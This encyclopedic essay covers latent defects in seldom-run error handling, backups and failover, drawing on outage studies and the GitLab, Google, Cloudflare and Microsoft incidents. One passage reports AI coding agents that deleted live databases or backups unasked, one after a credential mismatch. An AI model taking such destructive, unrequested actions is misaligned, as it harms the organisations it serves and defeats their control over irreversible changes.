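# Latent defects in rarely exercised error-handling and contingency paths

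## Why defects survive in branches that seldom run

A contingency branch is a part of a system, plan or procedure that runs only when a stated abnormal condition occurs. Examples include the exception handler in a payment program, the relief valve on a boiler, the checklist for an engine fire, and the line in a work plan that reads "if the copy fails, restore the backup". An occasion when such a branch has to work is called a demand. Demands are usually rare because the people who build a system also try to prevent the abnormal conditions, so a mistake in the branch can go unnoticed for years. Such a mistake is a latent defect, a fault that is present but shows no effect until a demand or a test brings it out.

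Contingency branches are most familiar in program code, but equipment has them too, in the form of valves, standby generators and circuit breakers. Trained people keep them in memory and in manuals, like a pilot who has practised landing without engines. More recently, they have also appeared in learned policies, which are rules for choosing actions that a computer derives from training data and no programmer wrote. A learned policy can determine where a driverless car pulls over. It can also determine the response to an error message by an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a database or a file store.

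### What ordinary use does to defects

Much of the debugging of heavily used software happens after release, as users unintentionally expose its defects. For example, thousands of customers place slightly different orders through a checkout page. The page crashes when one of them enters a surname with an apostrophe, she complains, and a programmer fixes it that week. Ordinary use doesn't expose defects in the same program's code for handling a full disk, because the disk has never been full.

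*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. A fault is active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. When the apostrophe fault became active, the resulting error led to a failure that a customer could see, and only that failure led to a repair. A latent defect in a contingency branch is a dormant fault triggered by the abnormal condition the branch was written to handle. Avižienis and colleagues also point out that many errors never reach the part of the system that users can perceive, so a branch can run and produce an error without anyone noticing.

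Backups are a common example. The blog post *Automatically test your database backups* (2017) explains that most backups never need restoring, so nobody notices when a change stops them from working.

Equipment, people and learned policies also miss the corrections that frequent use would prompt, and each has a further weakness. A valve that nobody opens can corrode shut. People forget steps they do not practise. A learned policy is trained on few examples of rare situations, and once in service it does not improve through use unless someone collects its mistakes and retrains it.

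### Latent conditions

The psychologist James Reason gave the general idea its best-known form in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990). He distinguished active failures, the errors of people at the controls, from latent failures, decisions or actions whose damage may lie dormant until a local trigger brings it out. Latent failures come mostly from people far from the controls, such as designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. In *Human error* (2000), Reason wrote instead of "latent conditions", a term that carries less blame, since the decisions behind them may have been reasonable.

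Reason's category of latent conditions is broader than latent defects in contingency branches. It includes conditions that provoke errors, such as understaffing and fatigue. It also includes lasting weaknesses in a system's defences, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures, and latent defects are among these weaknesses. Reason compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when holes in many slices line up. Many of these defences are contingency branches, such as automatic shutdowns and emergency procedures, and a hole in one has no visible effect as long as the others hold.

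Reason cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The analysis identified 387 root causes and attributed 52% of them to human performance. Deficient procedures or documentation accounted for 43% of the human performance problems, and failure to follow procedures for 16%. Reason attributed about 8% of all root causes to operators. The figures support his claim that most trouble starts away from the controls, but they do not separate emergency procedures from everyday ones or show how long each defect went undetected.

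In 1990 James Reason called his comparison of latent failures with dormant germs in a body "far from being a workable theory", and said it would fail if people could recognise such failures only in hindsight. By 2000 he was asserting that people can find and remedy latent conditions before an accident. That is easier to accept for a contingency branch than for an organisation at large, because a branch is a specific path that someone can run on purpose.

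Reason also explained why organisations are slow to do so. Feedback about production is quick and clear, whereas feedback about safety is intermittent, often deceptive, and may not convince anyone until after a major accident. Managers who receive bad news sometimes respond by listing the safety devices and safe practices already in place, but such a list doesn't show whether any of the devices would work.

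### How a sound branch goes bad

A branch that was once correct can also stop working without anyone editing it, because the things it depends on change. A library moves to a new version, a data file gains a column, or the password that only the restore script uses expires. Traffic triples, and a standby server that could have handled last year's load fails as soon as it takes over. The one engineer who knew the procedure leaves, or a vendor replaces the model behind an agent. When a change like this breaks the main path, someone tends to complain the same day, but a broken contingency branch can go unnoticed until it is needed.

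GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, documented a case in unusual detail. On 31 January 2017 its engineers were repairing replication, the continuous copying of the live database to a standby server. They had wiped the standby to start afresh. One of them then mistook the live server for the standby and ran a deletion on it. The engineer stopped the deletion a second or two later, but around 300 GB was already gone and the company needed its backups.

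GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the company's database backups were missing. A daily job should have created them with pg_dump, a tool whose major version has to match the database's. The database ran PostgreSQL 9.6. GitLab's packaging system chose the tool's version by looking for a database directory, but the job ran on an application server without one, so the system defaulted to version 9.2. The tool stopped with an error, and when engineers opened the backup storage area, it was empty.

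The job sent an email alarm when it failed, and that alarm was itself a contingency branch. The receiving mail server rejected the emails because they did not meet DMARC, a check against forged senders, so this latent defect hid the one in the backup job. The backup job ran every day, but nobody had exercised the restore. According to the postmortem, this was because the procedure had no owner, so nobody was responsible for testing it.

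The causes were ordinary. GitLab had not turned on its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because staff assumed the other backups were sufficient. During the repair, the database would not restart until engineers lowered its connection limit from 8,000, a setting that had caused no trouble for almost a year.

In its first notice about the incident, GitLab (2017) wrote that none of its five backup and replication techniques was working reliably or set up in the first place. According to the postmortem, another kind of disk snapshot did work as intended, but its purpose was to fill a test environment. An engineer had happened to take one by hand about six hours before the deletion, and the company recovered from that. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment ran on cheap, slow disks. The loss still affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments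 and 700 new user accounts. According to its handbook, GitLab's current recovery policy provides for automated restores of its backups and regular tests of the restore procedures. One incident cannot show how common such defects are, but a 2014 study of distributed systems examined that question with a larger set of failures.

### The arithmetic of exposure

If a system executes a certain branch in one of every 10,000 runs on average, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all skip the branch is 0.9999^n. That chance is 37% for 10,000 runs and still 5% for 30,000. In practice, the conditions that trigger such a branch often cluster, since one network outage can cause a hundred timeouts within an hour. At the same average rate, clustering makes long idle stretches more likely.

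A branch that has run a few times and always worked could still be unreliable. If it fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the bound is about 3/n once n is larger than 30 or so, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading about operations with a complication rate of zero.

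| Trials without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The n in this formula should be the number of times the branch has run, but it is easy to use the number of times the whole system has run. Suppose the same system completes 30,000 runs with no bad outcome. The 95% upper bound on its rate of bad outcomes is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, which is also how often the branch runs. At that level, the record is compatible with a branch that fails every time. The branch itself will have run only about three times, and three successes give an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 successes, or some three million system runs if the team relies on natural demands.

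The formula also applies only if past trials resemble the next demand. Successes from before a database upgrade are weak evidence of how the branch will behave after it, so n can fall back towards zero even if no failure has occurred.

The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% bound to be conservative may backfire in later decisions. A planner who uses 3/n as the failure rate of every branch that has not failed in n trials will rank those branches by how often they were tested. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, which expresses what is already known about the failure rate as a probability distribution, updates it with the trial results, and uses the whole updated distribution to make the decision. For a restore script, that prior knowledge would include how often similar scripts have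 failed elsewhere.

### A database move with three approved branches

A company approves an AI agent's plan to move a customer database to a new server. Because the move may go wrong, the reviewers approve three contingency branches along with the main steps. If a request times out, the agent may retry it. If the copy damages data, the agent may restore the database from a snapshot, a copy of the data saved at one point in time. If anything else goes wrong, it must stop and page the on-call engineer. The move goes well, and the company reuses the plan for its other databases.

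The reviewers were right to approve each branch at the time, but their judgement depended on surrounding conditions that can change while the plan stays the same.

| Branch | What made it safe at approval | What can change later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry after a timeout | A timeout meant that the server had not carried out the request | Under heavier load the server carries out the request but answers late, so a retry writes the same records twice |
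| Restore from a snapshot | The snapshot was recent, complete and stored apart from the live data | The snapshot job starts to fail after an upgrade, or the database grows until a restore takes a day |
| Stop and page the engineer | Someone who knew the system answered within minutes, and a half-finished move did no harm | The rota changes and the page reaches a stranger, or customers now write to both copies during the move |

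All of this can happen without anyone editing the plan, so a reader who opens it a year later finds the same three branches and the same signatures.

In recent accidents with real agents, the outcome has depended on whether the data could be restored. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reports that in April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the live database with a single call to the company's cloud provider. The call also deleted the recent backups, which were on the same storage volume, and the newest usable copy was three months old. The agent had encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do. According to the founder's post, quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the provider's interface did not require confirmation.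 The location of the backups is better established than the agent's reasons for the deletion. The agent later wrote a confession that it had guessed, but a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of what caused the action.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, July 2026) describes another agent that mistook a live database for a test one. The backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers a similar report from Sweden in October 2026, about the finished season of a television series. The programme's director blamed a failed backup system, while the broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. These press accounts disagree or are vague about the agents' role, but in all of them a deletion did lasting damage because the restore was missing or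 incomplete.

The exposure arithmetic also applies to the company's plan. Suppose the agent has moved 200 databases without an incident. If one move in 20 meets a timeout, the retry branch has run about ten times, and ten successes put an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. If one move in 1,000 needs a restore, there is an 82% chance that the restore branch has never run. A manager who renews the approval because of the 200 clean moves therefore has little evidence that the retry works and probably none that the restore does, even if the approval record lists both as approved.

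## What outage studies and recent outages show about error handling

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) examined how small faults turn into large outages in five open-source systems that store or process data across many computers. Cassandra and HBase are databases, HDFS is a file system, MapReduce runs large batch calculations, and Redis keeps data in memory for fast access. All five are designed to keep working when one computer, called a node, fails, so they depend on their contingency branches.

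### What the 2014 study found

The team used the public databases where users and developers report faults in these systems. It selected severe failures reported in 2010 or later and excluded reports that a developer had both filed and taken on to fix, since those probably came from testing. It randomly sampled 198 of 17,216 reported failures, about 40 per system. Two people investigated each failure separately before agreeing on a classification, and the team reproduced 73 by hand.

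Forty-eight of the 198 failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), a hardware fault, a wrong setting or an ordinary bug had caused an error that the system could have survived. The software detected the error and signalled it, for example by throwing an exception, which interrupts the normal flow of a program and passes control to a handler. The handler then responded incorrectly, which turned the error into a catastrophic failure.

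Incorrect error handling played a part in only 25% of the other 150 failures. These figures imply that about 82 of the 198 failures involved mishandled errors, and that more than half of those were catastrophic, compared with four of the remaining 116 or so.

In all but one of the catastrophic cases, the developers had foreseen the error and written code to check for it, so the problem was usually how the handler responded.

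| Mistake in the handler | Share of catastrophic failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | HBase was splitting an overgrown table when the file system returned an error. The old part was already gone, the new parts did not exist yet, and the handler wrote a line to the log |
| It shut down the whole cluster for an error that did not warrant it | 8% | HDFS developers wanted a storage node to stop if its software version was wrong, but their handler caught every kind of error, so a glitch in the central server stopped all the storage nodes |
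| It was unfinished, with a "TODO" or "FIXME" note | 2% | A rare restart left MapReduce jobs hanging on a cluster of 4,000 nodes, and a user had to log in to each one |
| It was wrong in a way specific to the system, and failed whenever it ran | 23% | A rare sequence of events in HBase raised an exception, and the handler took down the cluster |
| It did not allow for a complex situation | 34% | A client with faulty memory reported nearly every HDFS block it read as corrupt, and the central server marked the blocks as lost without checking them |

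Yuan and colleagues call the ignored errors, unwarranted shutdowns and unfinished handlers trivial mistakes because a reviewer can spot them without knowing the system. These mistakes account for 35% of the catastrophic failures. Any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the defects behind another 23%. The team thinks simple testing or review could have prevented both groups, which make up 58% of the catastrophic failures.

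Some of the handlers were poor because developers did not expect them to run. The team built a tool called Aspirator to find the trivial mistakes, and while checking other code with it, they found an empty handler in HBase with the comment "Will never happen". The code created a time range from one timestamp to the next, which would be invalid only if it ended before it started. That can happen if the timestamp is the largest number the computer can store, because adding one makes it wrap round to a negative number. The developers later fixed the handler. The team also attributes neglect to factors such as release deadlines and poorly documented exceptions from other people's libraries.

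### Three nodes are enough, if the tester knows the sequence

Of the failures, 98% can be reproduced on three nodes or fewer, and 84% on one or two. The figures for catastrophic failures are nearly the same. Only one failure needed a very large setup. In that case, Redis hung when the number of client connections exceeded an operating system limit. Yuan and colleagues also found that unit tests, which are small automated tests of one part of a program, could reproduce 77% of the failures.

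A team can therefore test error handling on those three nodes, without a copy of its production cluster, but it needs to know which events to trigger. In the study, 77% of the failures required more than one event, such as a write, then a configuration change, then the start of another node. The order of events mattered in 88% of those cases. Of all the failures, 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time.

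Yuan and colleagues already knew which exception handler was wrong when they estimated that simple tests would have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. A tester without that knowledge has to consider every handler, and HDFS alone had 2,652. The developers already used unit tests, random error injection and automatic bug finders, so the sample consists largely of defects that those methods had missed. Yuan and colleagues recommend working backwards from each handler to a test that reaches it. This is more practical than waiting for random tests to produce the right sequence of events, but it still requires writing a great many tests.

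### What the 92% does and does not measure

Yuan and colleagues found that 92% of the catastrophic failures they studied involved bad error handling. This doesn't mean that handlers get 92% of errors wrong. The study could not measure that share, as they acknowledge, because nobody files a report when a handler works.

The share of catastrophic failures that involve bad error handling doesn't show how often error handlers fail. Suppose a system signals 100,000 errors in a year and mishandles 11 of them, each time with catastrophic results, and has one more catastrophic failure from an unrelated cause. Bad error handling is then involved in 11 of 12 catastrophic failures, or 92%, although the handlers worked 99.99% of the time. If the system had signaled only 22 errors and mishandled 11, the share would still be 92%, but the handlers would have failed half the time. An engineer therefore can't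 learn from this study whether a particular handler works.

The design of the five systems also pushes the number up. They are built so that no single fault should take down the whole service, so a fault usually has to get past some error handling before it becomes catastrophic. A high share would be likely even if the handlers were good. The design doesn't explain in the same way why many of the mistakes were trivial, and that finding is more useful to someone deciding what to check.

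The sample of catastrophic failures is also small. The study gives a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points for all 198 failures, but an exact 95% confidence interval for 44 out of 48 runs from about 80% to 98%. HBase accounts for 21 of the 48 and Cassandra for only two, so the breakdown by type of mistake depends heavily on how HBase's developers wrote their handlers. The reports are more than a decade old and came from users of open-source software. The researchers note that users tend to report configuration mistakes in discussion forums, which the study did not search.

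An older study suggests that the share of failures caused by bad error handling varies a great deal between systems. According to Yuan and colleagues, a study of failures in IBM's MVS operating system from 1986 to 1989 attributed 21% of all failures, and 36% of those with high impact, to incorrect error recovery. In both studies, bad error handling was more common among the worst failures, but IBM's 36% is well under half the 92% found in 2014. The systems and definitions differ, so the gap isn't evidence that error handling became worse. Only a new sample from current software could show whether the share is still as high as in 2014.

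Gunawi and colleagues (2016) studied outages of commercial Internet services in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, using news stories and public post-mortems. They argued that spare components prevent outages only if the entire recovery chain works, including failure detection, the failover code and the backup that takes over. Public accounts often omit the cause of an outage, so they are weak evidence for estimating the share of outages due to each cause. They do cover operating companies, whose internal failure records Yuan and colleagues could not see.

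Three later outages, at Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft, have unusually detailed public accounts. They are well known because they were large, and most of the details come from the companies responsible.

### Google Cloud, June 2025: no handler for a blank field

Google's Service Control system authorises requests to the company's cloud services and checks them against quotas. It runs separately in each region. According to Cyber Security News, engineers deployed a feature on 29 May 2025 that added more quota checks.

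Google installed the new version region by region, a safeguard meant to expose a bad version in one place before it reaches the others. But the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the rollout tested only the service's existing functions. Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), states that the failing code path "was never exercised during this rollout".

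At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database tables that Service Control reads. The database copied the change around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control ran the new code, tried to use a value that did not exist, and crashed. It then repeatedly restarted and crashed. Cyber Security News reported that the outage lasted up to seven hours.

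The code lacked a rule for handling an incomplete policy, such as rejecting it or continuing with the last valid one, which would have prevented the outage. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, Google also said it would have caught the problem in staging if the code had been behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects at a time. But turning on the code doesn't make it run, so someone would also have had to test a policy there that triggered it. The flag would more reliably have limited how many projects and regions crashed at once.

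BTW Media's *One policy every region* reports that resources customers were already running mostly kept working, while the interfaces for inspecting, changing, scaling and recovering them were widely impaired. A customer whose emergency plan was to start more servers in another Google region might have been unable to do so.

According to a summary of Google's report, published on the technical site BestHub, the copies of Service Control that restarted during the recovery did not use randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits for a random and increasing time before trying again. They all started together and overloaded the database they needed. Yuan and colleagues describe similar behaviour in Amazon's 2011 outage, when storage nodes that could not find space kept searching without backing off enough and added to the network traffic. Retrying is reasonable for one program,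 but thousands of programs retrying at once can prolong an outage.

### Cloudflare, December 2025: a killswitch on an untried kind of rule

Cloudflare carries web traffic for other companies and filters out attacks. On 5 December 2025, it had an outage caused by using a safeguard that its staff knew well. The company's report includes the faulty lines of code (Cloudflare, 2025).

Cloudflare engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The company's firewall had to inspect larger requests, so they began raising its limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte through a gradual rollout. They noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the new limit. The tool did not affect customers and nobody needed it then, so they decided to turn it off.

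Cloudflare's staff did this with a killswitch, which quickly disables a rule that is causing problems. They had used it in several earlier incidents, and they followed the written procedure for it. The command went out through a global configuration system, which sends changes to every server within seconds rather than rolling them out gradually.

Most firewall rules have an action such as "block" or "log". The test rules were attached to a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. Nobody had ever applied the killswitch to an "execute" rule. The switch correctly skipped the rule, so the further set produced no results. Because the rule's action was "execute", code later in the same process still tried to store those results, in an object that didn't exist because the rule had been skipped. The program stopped with an error, and visitors received an error page.

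The change went out at 08:47 UTC and took full effect a minute later. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, staff reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The outage affected customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's proxy and its managed set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic.

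According to Cloudflare, the error had been in the code for many years. The killswitch had worked reliably during that time, but only on rules with other actions. A safeguard can run regularly and still contain a combination that has never run. In this case, staff were using the killswitch, an emergency tool, for housekeeping.

The same command did no harm in Cloudflare's newer proxy, which is written in Rust, a language with stricter checks on missing values. Cloudflare argues that languages with strong type systems prevent this kind of error. The comparison supports that claim because both versions received the same command, but it covers only one kind of mistake.

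Cloudflare had experienced a similar but longer outage on 18 November, when an unrelated change, also meant to protect customers against a security problem, spread to the whole network at once. The company then started work to stop a single update from doing such widespread damage, including gradual rollouts for configuration data and a return to a known good state when a file is corrupt. Cloudflare believes this work would have reduced the effect of the December outage, but the work was unfinished. The global configuration system was still under review when staff used it for the killswitch.

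Google and Cloudflare both released new program code in stages, but they sent data that could change the program's behaviour everywhere in seconds. The staged rollouts were designed to protect against code changes, so they did not limit the spread of data changes.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026: a failover that added to the load

The Microsoft outage began in code that handles ordinary connections rather than emergencies. Contingency branches then helped turn it into a worldwide failure that lasted almost a day. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a latent Windows defect specific to the configuration of the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, its email service. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) and El Cronista (2026) give the main times from Microsoft's final report.

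| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2026 | A change containing the defect starts to reach the gateway servers |
| 12 November, 01:07 | Traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, moves automatically to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft establishes that the trouble is the number of missing servers and not a surge in traffic |
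| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity |
| 13 November, 16:10 | The impact on users ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks queue for one shared resource and work stalls. The contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, who explained that the company's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores and had used different traffic. The change then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but apparently none of the traffic in that period combined the conditions of 12 November.

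A contingency branch had itself created one of those conditions. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, and that Teams failed over to the shared gateway about 15 hours before the outage. The failover worked as intended, but it also increased the load on the gateway and changed its mix of traffic.

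Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service. Lamanna first attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, but in its final report Microsoft attributed it to planned maintenance. Planned maintenance is easier to anticipate, because a company can include it in its tests. Microsoft says that the maintenance, the extra Teams traffic and the daily peak in North America were together within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

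When the first servers stopped responding, traffic management sent their users to the remaining ones. This is also a contingency branch, and in most failures it is the right response. If the total load stays the same and a fraction f of the servers is gone, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − f) times its usual load. That is 1.16 times with 14% of the servers gone, twice with half gone, and five times with 80% gone. More load made the defect more likely to take effect, so each failure increased the risk of the next. According to Lamanna, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. The final report, as IBTimes UK relates it, gives this figure for North America only.

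Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units and separates its regions, which should have contained the damage. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that this isolation failed because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. Once North America had run out of capacity, a working safeguard redistributed its traffic to other regions, and the failures spread with it. The public accounts do not show how far the outage would have spread if the isolation had held.

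Microsoft still had good reason to have failover. The company runs two separate gateway systems, and Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier than email because they could move to the other one, while Exchange Online could not. But the same kind of move had added to the load before the outage. Microsoft's planned repairs keep failover but restrict it. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists smaller failure zones, partitioned gateway capacity and a change in how Teams traffic responds to failures.

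### Recovery tools that did not fit the failure

Microsoft normally undoes a change through rollback, feature flags or gradual release to selected groups. Lamanna said none could quickly remove a defect that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the connection code to its earlier state. El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to the pool.

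Restored servers also failed again. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that the waiting traffic overloaded them, so engineers had to repair servers in groups and bring the traffic back gradually. The automated recovery processes were not built for a failure this broad. Some may have worked hundreds of times on single servers, but thousands of other healthy servers normally share the load when one returns.

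IBTimes UK also describes an internal memo in which Lamanna reportedly said the component had "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Surviving small failures for ten years is weak evidence that a system can recover from losing most of its fleet.

People also struggled with the unfamiliar state. Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, and another executive wrote that diagnostic data was scattered over several tracking systems. The engineers took three hours to rule out a traffic surge as the main problem. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that British hospitals meanwhile cancelled operations and some of their staff switched to paper records.

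In an earlier Microsoft outage, in 2020, one defect disabled both the staged deployment of an update and the automatic rollback meant to reverse it. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* reports that the company was updating Azure AD, the service that signs users in. Updates normally pass through five groups of servers over several days, beginning with one that holds no customer data. A latent defect prevented the deployment system from reading which group to target, so the update went to all five at once. Microsoft started an automatic rollback within minutes, but the same defect had corrupted the information the rollback needed, and engineers had to reverse the update by hand. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that appear to be independent. Counting staged deployment and automatic rollback as two independent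 safeguards would have overstated the system's safety.

### Whether a small test would have exposed the defects

Google's defect fits the 2014 findings well. One copy of Service Control and one policy with a blank field would have been enough to produce the crash every time.

Cloudflare's defect would also have appeared on a single server, but a simple test of each handler might not have caught it. The faulty statement works whenever an ordinary "execute" rule runs. Separate tests of the killswitch and of "execute" rules could therefore have run every statement involved and passed. Only a test that applied the killswitch to an "execute" rule would have failed, and someone would have had to think of that combination first.

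A test on a single Microsoft gateway server could probably have revealed the lock contention if the server had many cores and received the right traffic. It could not have revealed how redistributing traffic would spread the failure, because that depends on how much load the other servers already carry and whether the barriers between them hold. Yuan and colleagues counted the minimum number of nodes needed to trigger a failure. To learn how far a failure can spread, a company needs a model of the whole fleet or a controlled experiment on a large enough part of it.

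The recovery procedure has the same limitation. If an engineer had rehearsed the five steps on one server at a quiet hour, the server would probably have returned to service without difficulty, because it would have received only its usual share of the traffic.

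## Listing the branches and deciding which to keep

Before a team can test its contingency branches, it has to know which ones it has. Listing every exception handler is rarely practical in a system with thousands of them, such as HDFS. A register can instead have one entry for each abnormal condition and the planned response. This is how an entry might look for the restore branch of the database move:

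| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | The copied data does not match the original |
| Action | The agent restores the database from the latest snapshot |
| Dependencies | The snapshot job, storage separate from the live database, a restore tool of the right version, a valid password, free disk space |
| Owner | A named engineer and a deputy |
| Last real demand | None in 200 moves |
| Last test | 14 months ago, on a database a third of the present size |
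| Harm if it fails | The company loses customer data |
| Harm if it fires wrongly | The agent overwrites sound data with an older copy |

Each branch's trigger has to be defined narrowly enough that the count includes only events that exercise that branch. The ride-hailing company Uber runs its services in two regions, and either can take over the other's traffic. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports 25, 24, 16 and 13 regional failovers in the years from 2020 to 2023. But "full-peak" failovers, in which more than half the cities move during the busiest hours, took up fewer than 20 hours a year on average. A team that counted every regional failover as a use of the full-peak procedure would overestimate how much practice it had with that procedure.

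Dependencies are the hardest field to complete. Uber found 4,155 dependencies that could let a failure in a less critical service disrupt a more critical one. It found 3,041 of them by monitoring live traffic and the other 1,114, including some in paths that seldom ran, by analyzing source code.

### Where branches hide

Many branches come from libraries. LangChain4j, a toolkit for building applications on language models, retries ordinary calls up to twice by default, according to *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026). A programmer who wraps those calls in a general retry library adds a second loop around the first. A gateway between the application and the model provider may add more retries and fallbacks, which the application's own metrics do not show. Nested loops multiply the number of attempts. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives the example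 of five layers of services that each try three times, which can increase the load on the database at the bottom 243-fold (3^5).

Automated code searches find only some of these loops. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) describes pattern-matching rules that found retry code in 23 of 200 software projects. By the paper's estimate, a third of the other 177 also contained retry code, so the rules probably missed more than half of the projects with retries.

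Timeouts are easy to overlook because they look like settings rather than branches. An Amazon engineer found a timeout of about 20 milliseconds that included the time needed to open a secure connection, so some requests timed out whenever a new server started, although nothing was wrong. Amazon often sets a timeout by choosing an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 0.1%. For a service with a million requests a day, that means about 1,000 unnecessary timeouts daily, so the register needs to include what happens after a timeout.

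AI agents have similar branches in the harness, the software that passes tool results to the model and carries out its actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions that programmers make in code and rarely write down. One hidden branch is a default value that applies when the code starting a helper agent does not specify a role, which can give the helper instructions meant for another mode. Another is a backup model that answers when the chosen one is overloaded. In a test of Joshi's own harness, it reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running to completion. An agent that trusted the report might have run the command again. These results come from one developer's assessment of his own product, but they suggest specific places to look for hidden branches.

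Some branches leave no record when they run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, describes a model client that makes up to three attempts after any kind of error and does not record the individual attempts. Its owner could not fill in the date when a real error last triggered a retry without adding a log.

Manual workarounds don't appear in code either. The person compiling the register can find them by asking operators what they do when each system is down and by reading old incident tickets.

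### Removing a branch

In Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why the company almost never uses fallbacks. His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started showing shipping speeds for all its products. The supply chain database could not handle so many requests, so the web servers read the speeds from caches of recently used data. If a cache failed, its web server fell back to querying the database directly.

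This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The queries locked up the database and took down the website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped too, because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would just not have seen the shipping speeds. A test that disabled one cache would have passed, because the database was overloaded only when many caches failed together.

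Gabrielson argues that improving the main path usually does more for reliability than adding a fallback that seldom runs. A service can also return an error and let the caller decide what to do, or it can obtain what it needs in advance. For example, Amazon sends its cloud servers login credentials that remain valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the delivery system breaks.

His evidence is one company's experience, and he describes one outage in detail. Fallbacks that worked would be less memorable than ones that failed. Removing a fallback also doesn't remove the condition that triggered it. Amazon's product page would still have needed code to display a product without its shipping speed, although that branch would have put no load on the database.

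Whether an imperfect fallback is better than none depends on how much damage it can add. Suppose a failure causes a loss of L when there is no fallback. A fallback that works reduces the loss to zero, but with probability p the fallback also fails and increases the loss to L + E. Ignoring upkeep, the fallback is worth having if p(L + E) < L, or p < L/(L + E). If the wider Amazon outage cost 1,000 times as much as missing shipping speeds, the fallback had to work more than 99.9% of the time to be worthwhile. When a company has already lost its data, a failed restore often adds little damage, so even a restore that works half the time is worth keeping.

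Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary. If an airport's display boards fail, staff have to write gate numbers on whiteboards so that passengers can still find their flights, even though whiteboards are hard to read and keep up to date. GitLab's six-hour-old snapshot was also an imperfect fallback, but the company was much better off with it than without it.

### Making a branch routine

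A team can also redesign the system so that ordinary operation uses the branch. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed programs that operators stop only by crashing them and start only by running their recovery code. That code then runs at every start, so its defects are more likely to show up during ordinary operation. Their prototype, which could restart small components separately, completed 78% more client requests under faults than a version that could not.

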